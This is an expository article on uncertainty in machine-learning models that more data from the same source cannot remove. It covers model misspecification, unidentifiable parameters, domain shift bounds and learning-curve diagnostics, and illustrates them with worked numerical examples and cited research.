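# Uncertainty in learned models that more training data does not remove

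## What kind of uncertainty stays when the training set grows

A machine-learning model learns a relation between inputs and outputs from examples. More examples usually make the model better, but they do not remove all of its errors or all of its users' doubts about it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026), a review for physicists who use machine learning, calls the uncertainty that is left "systematic epistemic uncertainty". It is systematic because it remains no matter how much data is added from the same source, and epistemic ("relating to knowledge") because it comes from something people do not know rather than from chance.

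A bathroom scale can have the same problem. Suppose it reads 2 kg too high, and repeated readings of one person have a standard deviation of 1 kg. The average of N independent readings has a standard error of 1/√N kg, which is 0.1 kg after 100 weighings and 0.01 kg after 10,000, but the average is still about 2 kg too high. Its total error (root mean square) is √(2² + 1/N) kg, or 2.24 kg for one weighing and 2.00 kg for 100. More weighings bring this error closer to 2 kg but never below it, and a limit like this, which more data cannot lower, is called an error floor.

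Meanwhile, the stated precision becomes increasingly misleading. Someone who trusts the scale would give a 95% interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. With one weighing, that interval contains the true weight about 48% of the time. With four weighings, it does so about 2% of the time, and with a hundred, practically never. The additional data sharply reduce coverage, which is how often stated intervals contain the true value compared with how often they should.

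More readings will not reveal the offset either. A 70 kg person on this scale and a 72 kg person on an accurate one produce the same readings, so the true weight is unidentifiable, meaning that two hypotheses with different true weights predict exactly the same data. Weighing a 20 kg dumbbell ten times would reveal the offset, provided it is the same at every load, because the dumbbell's weight is known independently of the readings.

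### The parts of a learned model

*Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a chapter of the Particle Data Group's reference work for physicists, introduces the field with a task that has all the parts needed to carry the scale over to a learned model. A detector records deposits of energy, and a physicist wants to know whether an electron or a proton left them. Nobody has an explicit formula for the probabilities, but a simulator can generate labelled examples of both. A neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters, turns each set of deposits into a number. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average penalty for wrong outputs on the examples.

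The *training domain* is the source of the examples and the conditions under which they are produced, here the simulator and its settings. Its *support* is the set of inputs that can occur there. If the simulator never produces particles above a certain energy, the deposits that only those particles leave are outside the support. The *model class* is the set of input-output relations that the network can represent, one for each setting of its parameters. Physicists test the trained network on *held-out data*, which are examples from the same source that were not used in training. A network that does much worse on held-out data than on its training examples has overfitted.

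Held-out data come from the same domain as the training data. If the simulator describes the detector wrongly, both sets contain the same error, and more held-out examples would not reveal it. According to Duarte and colleagues, training on a faulty simulation may only produce a classifier that is less good than it could have been. They attribute the systematic uncertainty to measuring the classifier's performance on one kind of data and then applying the classifier to another.

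### Two distinctions that cross

Two pairs of words describe uncertainty in this field, and people often treat them as one pair. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and it remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the true relation between input and outcome. The pair statistical and systematic concerns what happens as the data grow: statistical uncertainty shrinks as more examples come from the training domain, and systematic uncertainty does not. Haußmann and colleagues cross the two pairs in a table, with these examples:

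| | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| **Statistical** | (empty) | Parameters that limited data leave loosely constrained; unstable training |
| **Systematic** | Quantum randomness; intrinsic detector noise | Imperfect modelling assumptions; missing theory |

One cell is empty because randomness in the outcome does not decline with sample size. Suppose a long-lived radioactive sample gives an average of 100 counts a minute. The counts in individual minutes vary by about 10 around that average, however long the experiment runs. After 100 minutes, the error bar on the average rate has shrunk to 1 count a minute. That error is epistemic because it concerns the rate, a fixed number that the experimenter does not know, though physicists sometimes call it statistical aleatoric uncertainty.

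The law of total variance puts the aleatoric and epistemic parts into one formula. Write $y_*$ for a future outcome at input $x_*$, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_*|x_*,\mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta|\mathcal{D}}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y_*|x_*,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta|\mathcal{D}}\big(\mathbb{E}[y_*|x_*,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

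The first term measures how much outcomes would vary if a given parameter setting were the true one, averaged over the settings that the data leave plausible. The second measures how much the predicted mean outcome varies across those settings.

For the next reading on the bathroom scale, the usual analysis gives an aleatoric term of 1 kg² and an epistemic term of 1/N kg². Neither term includes the 2 kg offset, because both cover only parameter settings inside the model class, and the class most people would use for a scale has no parameter for an offset. The forecast of the next reading (72 kg, give or take 1 kg) is still correct, but the estimate of the person's weight is wrong. This is why Haußmann and colleagues insist on saying whether an uncertainty concerns a future observation or a quantity inferred from the model.

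The aleatoric term is itself an estimate. Li's *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers learn its long-term statistics from historical records, so their description of the randomness improves with data and is in that respect epistemic.

### The four gaps

Haußmann and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty according to what separates the truth from the model that a training run produces. Let $p$ be the true probability of each outcome given the input. The *best-in-class model* $\hat p$ is the member of the model class closest to $p$ over the training domain, the one that unlimited data and perfect training would find. With only $N$ examples, perfect training would find $\hat p_N$ instead. An actual run yields $\hat p_{N,\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ stands for incidental features of training such as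 the random starting point, the order of the examples and when training stops. The true relation where people use the model is $\tilde p$, and $d$ is any measure of discrepancy between two such relations.

| Gap | Formula | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Training variability | $\Delta_{\text{train}}(N)=\mathbb{E}_\alpha[d(\hat p_{N,\alpha},\hat p_N)]$ | Better optimisation; combining several trained models |
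| Data variability | $\Delta_{\text{data}}(N)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_N}[d(\hat p_N,\hat p)]$ | More, or more informative, data |
| Model bias | $\Delta_{\text{model}}=d(p,\hat p)$ | A larger model class; better assumptions |
| Domain shift | $\Delta_{\text{shift}}=d(p,\tilde p)$ | New data; recalibration; knowledge of the domain |

Suppose the true relation is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model class contains only straight lines, fitted by least squares. A training run that stops early returns a line some way from the best fit to its data, which is training variability. Different noisy samples also give slightly different best fits. This data variability disappears as the samples grow, because the fits converge on the best-in-class model, y = x − 1/6. That line has a root-mean-square error of 0.075, and at x = 0.5 it predicts 0.33 where the true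 value is 0.25. Neither error depends on N. Both result from misspecification, meaning that the model class does not contain the true relation.

At x = 2, outside the support of the training data, the same line predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. Haußmann and colleagues describe domain shift as including queries outside the support, which would cover this error. Their formula, however, compares the true relation in the training domain with the true relation where the model is used. Here both are y = x², so $\Delta_{\text{shift}}$ is zero even though the prediction is off by more than 2. The term *distribution shift* is therefore best used for any difference between the training domain and the conditions of use, whether the relation has changed or only the inputs.

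Training variability and data variability both vanish in the ideal limit of unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so the review classes both as statistical. More data alone will not correct for poor optimisation. Model bias and domain shift are classed as systematic, and their formulas do not contain $N$. The review describes this split as conceptual and not strictly separable in practice, since a misspecified model can also behave differently on small samples. It also notes that $\Delta_{\text{shift}}$ cannot normally be observed, and that whether an uncertainty estimate rises under a shift depends on the method used to produce it.

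In the conclusion of their review, Haußmann and colleagues write that the systematic part, misspecification and distribution shift, "require revised modelling assumptions, new information, or dedicated stress tests". They leave the detail to a companion article on robustness. A stress test probes a stated way in which the model could fail outside ordinary held-out data. It mostly shows how large the problem is, whereas new assumptions or new information can fix it.

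### Why the definitions conflict

Much of the literature defines epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data would remove, so "systematic epistemic" uncertainty is close to a contradiction. The problem is partly an old one, which Fox and Ulkumen (2011) connect with the dispute between frequentists, who treat probability as the long-run frequency of events, and Bayesians, who treat it as a degree of belief.

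Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it "by gathering more data or by refining models", and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. The label thus depends on the modeller and the model. In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel on earthquake hazard gives an example. For a site in the eastern United States, an analyst can treat earthquakes as random events spread over a region, or can model individual faults whose number, position and state of stress are uncertain. Since little is known about the faults, the total uncertainty is about the same in both models, but far more of it is epistemic in the fault model.

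This relativity has a limit. Haußmann and colleagues accept the relativity for a die, whose roll someone with enough microscopic information could in principle predict. But in standard quantum mechanics, no richer model can recover a definite outcome for radioactive decay.

The two terms became popular in machine learning after work by Gal and Kendall in 2016 and 2017. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen for the distinction, but define epistemic uncertainty as what "can be explained away given enough data". This leaves out refining the model, which the earlier definition included. They make an exception for inputs unlike the training data, and their experiments show that the exception is needed.

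Kendall and Gal trained a network to label the pixels of road scenes from a dataset called CamVid, and estimated its epistemic uncertainty from how much its output varied between runs with random parts of the network switched off. When they went from a quarter of the training images to all of them, the estimate on road scenes fell from 1.96 to 1.36 (in thousandths). The estimate on unfamiliar indoor scenes from another dataset, NYUv2, did not fall, going from 10.9 to 11.8.

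Kendall and Gal's second task was estimating depth from a single photograph. With four times as many training images from the Make3D dataset, the estimated epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 2.78 on the same kind of image and from 15.0 to 4.87 on indoor scenes. It was still higher indoors, as they point out. But an estimate of epistemic uncertainty can shrink when the model's ignorance does not, and they give no error figures for the indoor scenes to show whether the network's predictions there became more accurate or only more consistent.

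In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) trace part of the confusion to Kendall and Gal's definitions, which use each word for several quantities. "Aleatoric" covers both the spread that would remain in a model's predictions after infinite data and the spread of outcomes in the process that generates the data. These are equal only if the model would match the process with infinite data. "Epistemic" covers both uncertainty about parameters and the amount by which infinite data would reduce predictive uncertainty.

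They propose to start from a decision and the loss that a wrong choice would cause. Uncertainty is then the loss a person expects from the best action under current beliefs, and its reducible part is how much new data should lower that loss. If the loss is squared error, this uncertainty is the variance. They keep it strictly separate from performance against an outside reference, with good reason. After infinitely many weighings, a person who trusts the scale has no uncertainty left about the weight, reducible or otherwise, but is still wrong by 2 kg.

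Duarte and colleagues note that some authors equate aleatoric uncertainty with statistical uncertainty and epistemic with systematic, and then call the epistemic kind reducible. This sounds backwards to many physicists, who picture running the same experiment for longer, which reduces the statistical error but not the systematic error. Risk analysts have in mind collecting different types of data, which could inform the model itself. Duarte and colleagues attribute the apparent paradox to these different points of view. They also remark that many errors physicists label systematic are statistical in origin, since auxiliary measurements constrain them and those measurements improve with more data.

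The word "model" causes more confusion, because in physics it usually means the theory and the detector as a simulator represents them, while in machine learning it means the trained function or its class. So a machine-learning researcher who reports low epistemic uncertainty usually means that the examples tightly constrain the network's parameters. Duarte and colleagues write that this has little to do with systematic uncertainty as particle physicists use the term. The simulator that produced the examples may still represent the detector incorrectly.

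## Why more data of the same kind cannot remove it

More examples from the training domain help determine which member of the model class fits that domain best. That member may still give the user a wrong answer, because the model class may not contain the true relation, the examples may carry no information about the user's input, or the relation may be different where people use the model.

### False assumptions

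For the straight line fitted to the curve y = x², with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the least-squares slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must also pass through the average point, (1/2, 1/3), so the best-in-class model is y = x − 1/6. The gap between the curve and this line is x² − x + 1/6, which gives an error floor of 1/180 in mean square, or 0.075 in root mean square. Neither the best line nor its error floor depends on the sample size, so more examples only bring the fitted line closer to y = x − 1/6.

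An analyst who does not know that the relation is curved will also misjudge the error. Suppose each measured y includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the analyst uses the standard regression formula to put 95% intervals around the line. Typical intervals are:

| Examples | At x = 0.5, where the truth is 0.25 | At x = 2, where the truth is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.309 to 0.358 | 1.70 to 1.96 |
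| 10,000 | 0.331 to 0.336 | 1.82 to 1.85 |

The intervals are wider at x = 2 because an error in the slope has a larger effect further out. But the formula assumes the true relation is a line, so a hundred times more data only makes the intervals ten times narrower around the same wrong values.

The same thing happens with far more complicated models. Many training methods are versions of maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Training a classifier to give the correct labels high probability is one example. Least squares is another, if the noise is Gaussian with a fixed spread. Let $g$ be the true distribution of the data and $f_\theta$ the model's distribution with parameters $\theta$. As the data grow, the average log-probability that the model gives to the examples approaches its expected value under $g$. Lecture notes from Stanford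 University split that value into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_g[\log f_\theta(X)] = \mathbb{E}_g[\log g(X)] - D_{KL}(g\,\|\,f_\theta)$$

The parameters affect only $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero only if they are the same. Maximum likelihood makes the data as probable as possible, so it finds the model in the class with the smallest divergence. This is the true distribution if the class contains it, and otherwise the closest approximation the class allows.

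*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) gives the conditions under which the estimate converges to such a limit. The limit may or may not be the quantity the analyst wants, and the standard significance tests become invalid. The paper provides replacements that stay valid, but they apply only to the best-in-class model. In the example above, the usual formula understates the standard error of the slope by about 9%, because the line fits worst at the ends of the range, where the points most influence the slope. A corrected interval would contain 1, the slope of the best line, as often as it should, but the true curve has a slope of 4 at x = 2.

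Misspecification can't be detected from the scatter of the estimates either. In a review of White's monograph on the subject, Shalizi notes that estimates often still follow a bell curve when the misspecification is quite bad.

Bayesian methods have the same limit. A Bayesian analyst gives each parameter setting a prior probability and updates it with the data to get a posterior probability. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set that depends on the model, the prior and the actual distribution of the observations. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that the posterior concentrates near the distributions in the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one. If there is only one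 such distribution, the epistemic term in the law of total variance goes to zero even though the error remains, because that term measures only the spread of predictions across the posterior.

Several members may also be equally good, and Berk found that the posterior then need not settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the analyst allows only a 40% or a 60% chance of heads and starts with even odds between them. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so 12 more heads than tails gives odds of 130 to 1. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 12 about nine times in ten. The analyst will therefore usually be more than 99% sure of one of two false hypotheses. If the tosses continue long enough, the analyst will become just as sure of the other.

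The best-in-class model also depends on where the training inputs lie. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 2, the best line would be 2x − 2/3, which predicts 3.33 at x = 2. "Best" refers to the fit in one domain, so someone working in another has no particular reason to prefer that model.

A Bayesian analysis can fail to converge even on the best model in its class. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated data by tossing a fair coin for each point. On heads, the input was a random number between −1 and 1 and the outcome was noise around zero. On tails, the input and the outcome were both exactly zero. In one version, the model class consisted of polynomials of every degree up to 50, each with noise of constant strength. The true average outcome is zero at every input, which a polynomial of degree 0 represents perfectly.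 The only false assumption is that the noise is constant, since half of the points have none.

With 100 points, the Bayesian prediction overfitted the noise, although less than unpenalized least squares did. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models that predicted badly. The same analysis did very well when it used only the points for which the model was correct, so the additional points cause the failure, even though they lie exactly on the right curve.

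Grünwald and van Ommen trace this to Bayesian updating favouring predictions that give the observed outcomes high probability, which are not always the ones with small squared error. A Bayesian prediction averages over many curves. Roughly, when the curves lie close together near zero and spread apart elsewhere, their average has little spread near zero and more elsewhere, which is closer to the true noise than any single polynomial with constant noise can get. The wiggly curves therefore gain probability even though they predict the average outcome badly.

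The evidence for this failure comes from simulations, not a proof, and Grünwald and van Ommen write that whether it occurs in real data needs further study. In a version with a single large model, the Bayesian analysis recovered, but only with far more data than a correct model would need. Giving the data less weight relative to the prior restored good predictions.

A model class so large that it is almost certain to contain the truth would remove the 0.075 floor between 0 and 1, but it would not settle the prediction at x = 2. Large neural networks come close to this within the range of their training data. Such a class contains x², but it also contains a function that equals x² up to x = 1 and x² + (x − 1) from there on. Both fit every possible training example equally well, but at x = 2 the first predicts 4 and the second predicts 5. Underspecification, where models that score equally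 on held-out data behave differently elsewhere, can arise this way.

### Data that carry no information about the question

Robin Young gives the simplest case of this second problem, a machine with two buttons. Button 0 lights a red or a green lamp at random on each press. Button 1 always lights the same colour, which the manufacturer chose by tossing a coin. All the training data come from button 0, and a user wants to predict what button 1 will do.

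Young (2026) states the example without the machine in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. The input X is 0 or 1, and a hidden bit J is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At X = 0 the labels are fair coin flips whatever J is, and at X = 1 the label equals J. Any set of training labels collected at X = 0 is therefore as probable under J = 0 as under J = 1, so it cannot change the odds between them. In the machine version, the user starts with one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin toss, and a million presses of button 0 leave it unchanged, while a single press of button 1 removes it.

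Unlike the line through the parabola, this case involves no false assumption. The ideal model gives each colour a probability of one half. Across many such machines, each colour would appear half the time, as forecast. The forecast is as good as the data allow, but it does not help the user decide anything.

Young also considers the case where a small fraction η of the training examples comes from button 1 (X = 1). If the labels there are free of noise, one such example removes the uncertainty, so the expected uncertainty after n examples is (1 − η)ⁿ bits. With η at 1 in 10,000, about 0.90 bits remain after 1,000 examples and 0.37 bits after 10,000. This uncertainty is by definition statistical, since enough data from the same source would remove it. But after only 1,000 examples, it is nearly as large as it would be if the data never included button 1.

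Young uses the two-region example to attack the way the field describes epistemic uncertainty. Researchers often measure uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. Entropy, written H, is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. For a future outcome $Y_*$ and training data $D_n$, averaged over possible datasets, it splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(Y_*|D_n)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(Y_*|J,D_n)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(J;Y_*|D_n)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

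The aleatoric part is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew J. The epistemic part is the mutual information between J and the outcome, which is how much learning J would reduce the uncertainty. For button 1, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is one bit.

Epistemic uncertainty is commonly defined as the part that vanishes with more training data. The bit never vanishes, so under this definition it must be aleatoric. But the usual measure gives an aleatoric part of zero. Young concludes, as a theorem, that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both the usual measure and the usual definition.

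*Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) still presents mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which it says "typically diminishes as more or better data become available". The words "typically" and "better" leave room for exceptions. Many researchers would similarly defend the definition by saying that "reducible" means reducible in principle by some data, including data from pressing button 1.

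Young answers that this gives up the definition as stated. Whether an uncertainty is reducible now depends on which data someone can collect, and if any data at all count, the definition repeats the measure. Young therefore separates aleatoric uncertainty from two kinds of epistemic uncertainty. More of the same data removes the "sample-reducible" kind, while only data from elsewhere can remove the "mechanism-reducible" kind.

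Young also argues that people still use the narrow definition in practice, even if few would defend it when asked. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the source they already have. Researchers, including Kendall and Gal, check their estimates by showing that epistemic uncertainty falls as the dataset grows. A widely used estimator that Amini and colleagues published in 2020 has this decline built into its formula.

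The theorem's contribution to terminology is fairly modest. Young acknowledges that others had already distinguished the source of an uncertainty from whether anyone can reduce it, and Kendall and Gal made an exception for inputs unlike the training data. The theorem matters more in practice, because a user cannot tell from a single figure for epistemic uncertainty whether to collect more data of the same kind or different data. In the button example, collecting more of the same kind would waste money.

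Mechanism-reducible uncertainty is only part of what Haußmann and colleagues call systematic epistemic uncertainty. Young's analysis assumes that the prior gives some probability to the true hypothesis. If all the hypotheses are straight lines, the mutual information goes to zero as the data grow, so it does not reflect the error at x = 2.

#### The value of one more observation

Young derives an exact formula for how much a further observation Z would lower the epistemic term on average:

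$$\Delta \mathrm{EU}(Z) = \mathbb{E}[I(J;Z|D_n)] - \mathbb{E}[I(J;Z|Y_*,D_n)]$$

The positive term is the information that Z gives about J. The subtracted term is the information that Z would give about J to someone who already knew the answer $Y_*$. The proof rests on the fact that Z and $Y_*$ together give the same information about J in whichever order they arrive:

$$I(J;Z|D_n) + I(J;Y_*|Z,D_n) = I(J;Y_*|D_n) + I(J;Z|Y_*,D_n)$$

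Rearranging and averaging gives the formula. Pressing button 1 provides one bit about J but would provide nothing to someone who already knew the answer, so it is worth one bit. Pressing button 0 again provides nothing in either case, so it is worth zero bits.

If J is unidentifiable from the training domain, another observation from that domain gives no information about J. The positive term is then zero, so the observation cannot lower the epistemic term, but it can raise it. In Young's example, J and $Y_*$ are independent coin tosses, and a sensor shows only whether they match. Knowing J does not help predict $Y_*$ until the sensor is read. J then determines $Y_*$, so the epistemic term rises from zero to one bit.

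Such data do not make the user less sure of the answer, although Young calls them harmful. In the sensor example, the user has one bit of uncertainty about $Y_*$ both before and after the reading. The reading only moves that bit from the aleatoric part to the epistemic part. On average, more data never raise total uncertainty, so if the epistemic part rises, the aleatoric part must fall by at least as much.

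The effect also appears in a simulation with smooth curves. Young drew random curves from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, and took noisy measurements of them at inputs between −3 and 3. J determines which of two hypotheses holds. The hypotheses are identical within this range, but beyond it the vertical scale of the curves stays constant under one and grows with distance under the other. At x = 4, the epistemic term rose at every increase in sample size, from 0.01154 nats with 2 examples to 0.01446 with 32. (A nat is a unit of entropy, and one bit is 0.69 nats.) These figures average 2,000 simulated datasets in each of ten runs.

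More examples make the prediction at x = 4 more precise under each hypothesis, which makes the two predictions easier to tell apart. The term therefore rises by a quarter, but that is only 0.003 nats, and the maximum for two equally likely hypotheses is 0.69. At x = 8, much further from the data, the term stayed at 0.1155 nats for every sample size. The increase is negligible here, and it matters more that 16 times as many examples gave no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

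### A relation that differs where people use the model

In the button example, the same rules apply in training and in use, but the training data cover only part of them. The rules can also differ between training and use. For example, a spam filter trained on existing users' mail may serve a new user who defines spam differently.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, analyse this problem for classifiers that choose between two labels. They call the training domain the source and the conditions of use the target. Each has its own distribution of inputs and its own labelling rule. For a classifier $h$, let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the shares of source and target inputs that it gets wrong. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the model class satisfies

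$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

| Term | Meaning | Effect of more labelled source examples |
|---|---|---|
| Source error, $\varepsilon_S(h)$ | Share of source inputs that the classifier gets wrong | Training can lower it to the error of the best-in-class model |
| Divergence, $\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ | Estimated difference between source and target inputs, as far as it matters to this model class | None on the true difference |
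| Sampling term (the square root) | Allowance for estimating the divergence from $m'$ unlabelled inputs per domain; $d$ measures the flexibility of the class | None; it shrinks with more unlabelled inputs from both domains |
| Joint error, $\lambda$ | Lowest sum of source error and target error that any single member of the class achieves | None |

Two classifiers may disagree at different rates on source and target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest such difference for any pair in the model class. Estimating it requires inputs from both domains but no labels. In their experiments, Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better this classifier does, the further apart the domains are.

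The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the classifier that achieves the joint error λ. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They can disagree more often on the target than on the source, but by at most half the divergence. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. So the target error of $h$ is at most its source error, plus half the divergence, plus the errors of $h^*$ on both domains, which add up to λ. The sampling term appears because the true divergence is unknown.

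A simple spam filter shows the effect of λ. Suppose every message has a score between 0 and 1, the scores are spread evenly in both domains, and the model class consists of cut-offs above which the filter treats a message as spam. Existing users consider everything above 0.5 to be spam, but the new user considers only messages above 0.7 to be spam. With unlimited data from existing users, the filter's cut-off is exactly 0.5 and its source error is zero. The divergence is also zero, because the scores have the same distribution in both domains. But λ, the lowest combined error that any cut-off achieves on the two domains, is 0.2. The filter mislabels the 20% of the new user's messages that score between 0.5 and 0.7, and more labels from existing users would not change its cut-off.

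More source data cannot lower λ or the true divergence, and λ is harder to deal with because estimating it requires labels from the target. Ben-David and colleagues point out that someone with enough target labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, they treat λ as negligible. This is plausible because words of praise are much the same for books and kitchenware, but this justification comes from knowledge about reviews, not from the source data.

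λ can also be large when the labelling rule is the same everywhere. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, place source inputs at the odd multiples of a small step, all with the label 0, and target inputs at the even multiples, all with the label 1. No input occurs in both domains, so one rule can label all of them correctly. The two sets are so finely interleaved that their divergence is tiny. Yet a single cut-off that is right about the source is wrong about almost all of the target.

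A better algorithm would not solve this problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* proves that, without labelled target examples, neither a small divergence alone nor a small λ alone guarantees success for any algorithm, even if the labelling rule stays the same. These are worst-case results, so an algorithm may still do well on a particular task. But the paper also describes two tasks that an analyst cannot tell apart from the available data. Giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target helps greatly in one and does great damage in the other.

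Some methods try to reduce the divergence by training a network to produce features with the same distribution in both domains. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which these distributions match and the source error is small, but the classifier still fails on the target because the distribution of features within each class differs between the domains. In the bound above, such a method removes the divergence but leaves a large λ.

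A related bound in course slides by Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, makes the role of sample size easier to see. For a classifier trained on $n$ source examples, the target error is, with high probability, at most

$$\min_{h} \varepsilon_T(h) + 2C\sqrt{\frac{VC(\mathcal{H})}{n}} + 2\,\mathbb{E}_S|f_S - f_T| + 2\,d_{TV}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $VC(\mathcal{H})$ measures the flexibility of the model class, and $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the labelling rules. Only the square root contains $n$. The minimum is the lowest error that any model in the class can achieve on the target, and it is above zero if the class is too limited. The difference between $f_S$ and $f_T$ is the change in the relation. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ measures how much the two input distributions differ, and it reaches its maximum of 1 if they have no inputs in common, as with the two buttons. The bound is then above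 1, so it puts no useful limit on the error.

Bounds like these are often loose, so a large value does not prove that a classifier will fail. When Ben-David and colleagues applied classifiers trained on book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews, the estimated distance between the domains was already well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. They therefore use their theory to predict how the error changes, not how large it is.

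One such prediction concerns an analyst who has some labelled target examples as well as the source examples, and chooses how much weight to give each set. Let $A$ be the sum of half the divergence, the sampling term and λ. Relying on the source adds an error of about $A$, however many source examples there are. Relying on $m_T$ target examples adds an error of about $\sqrt{d/m_T}$, which shrinks as $m_T$ grows. Once $m_T$ exceeds $d/A^2$, the bound is lowest if the analyst ignores the source.

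In an illustration with $d$ = 1,601 and $A$ = 0.715, Ben-David and colleagues find that this point comes at about 3,130 target examples. Beyond it, even infinite source data is not worth using. They got this number by minimizing the bound rather than measuring errors, because each product category in their dataset had only 1,600 labelled reviews. But the errors they did measure followed the same pattern. With enough labelled clothing reviews, the best classifier used only those, no matter how many reviews of other products were available.

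## How to tell whether more data would help

A model's user can run a series of checks before collecting more data. The first needs only the existing data. Later ones need repeated measurements, artificial data with a known answer, or an explicit list of hypotheses.

### The learning curve

A learning curve plots held-out error against the size of the training set. To draw one, an analyst trains the same kind of model on random subsets of different sizes from the existing examples and measures each model's error on the same held-out data. Averaging the errors of several models at each size reduces the effect of which examples happened to be chosen.

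Suppose the mean squared error is 0.0200 with 1,000 examples, 0.0110 with 10,000 and 0.0101 with 100,000. One simple curve to fit is a + b/n, where a is the error floor and b/n is the part that shrinks as the number of examples n grows. The first two errors give b = 10 and a = 0.01. The curve predicts 0.0101 for 100,000 examples, which matches the third error. For a million examples it predicts 0.01001, so another 900,000 examples would lower the error by less than 1%.

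But a flat curve may only be a slow one. The second curve in this table fits the same three errors and has no floor at all:

| Examples | 0.01 + 10/n | 0.01/(1 + n/10⁸) + 10/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 10,000 | 0.0110 | 0.0110 |
| 100,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 10 million | 0.0100 | 0.0091 |
| 1 billion | 0.0100 | 0.0009 |

The three errors aren't enough to distinguish between these curves. We can use them to forecast the error after the next tenfold increase in data, where the two curves nearly agree, but not after a ten-thousandfold increase. Improvement can be this slow when informative examples are rare, such as when very few of the examples from the two-button machine come from button 1.

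A plateau may also come from the training procedure, for instance if every run stops too early. Researchers can check this by training longer and from different random starting points.

Finally, the curve shows error only within the domain of the held-out data. Only tests under distribution shift can reveal errors elsewhere, such as a flexible network's error in predicting the parabola at x = 2.

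### Separating noise from bias

A floor can also consist partly or wholly of noise, which no model could predict. Let $f$ be the true average outcome at an input, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, $\hat f$ the prediction of one trained model and $\bar f$ the average prediction over many training sets and runs. The expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-\hat f)^2] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(f-\bar f)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\hat f)}_{\text{variance}}$$

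*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025), a critique of current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, gives a general version of this decomposition for other measures of error. As the data grow, the variance shrinks, leaving a floor made up of noise and squared bias. A floor of 0.01 in squared error could come from a perfect model and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or from noise-free outcomes and a model that is wrong by 0.1 everywhere. Both give the same learning curve, but a better model would help only in the second case.

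Repeated labels can tell these cases apart. If an analyst measures the outcome twice at the same input, getting $y$ and $y'$ with independent noise, the difference between the two depends only on the noise. Half the average squared difference therefore estimates $\sigma^2$. The error of the model can also be estimated directly, because the noise cancels in the average of a product:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(y-y')^2]=\sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[(y-\hat f)(y'-\hat f)]=(f-\hat f)^2$$

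For the straight line fitted to the parabola, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the learning curve levels off at 0.0156. Repeated labels would show that about 0.0100 of this comes from noise, which leaves 0.0056 because a straight line can't match the curve. With two hundred pairs of repeated labels, the estimate of the noise variance has a standard error of about 10%, or 0.001, which is precise enough to show that noise doesn't account for all of the remaining error.

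The method detects only errors that the two labels do not share. Two readings from the bathroom scale have the same offset, and a model trained on such readings would learn it too, so the estimated bias would be zero. The method would also miss an error that two annotators share because they misread an instruction in the same way.

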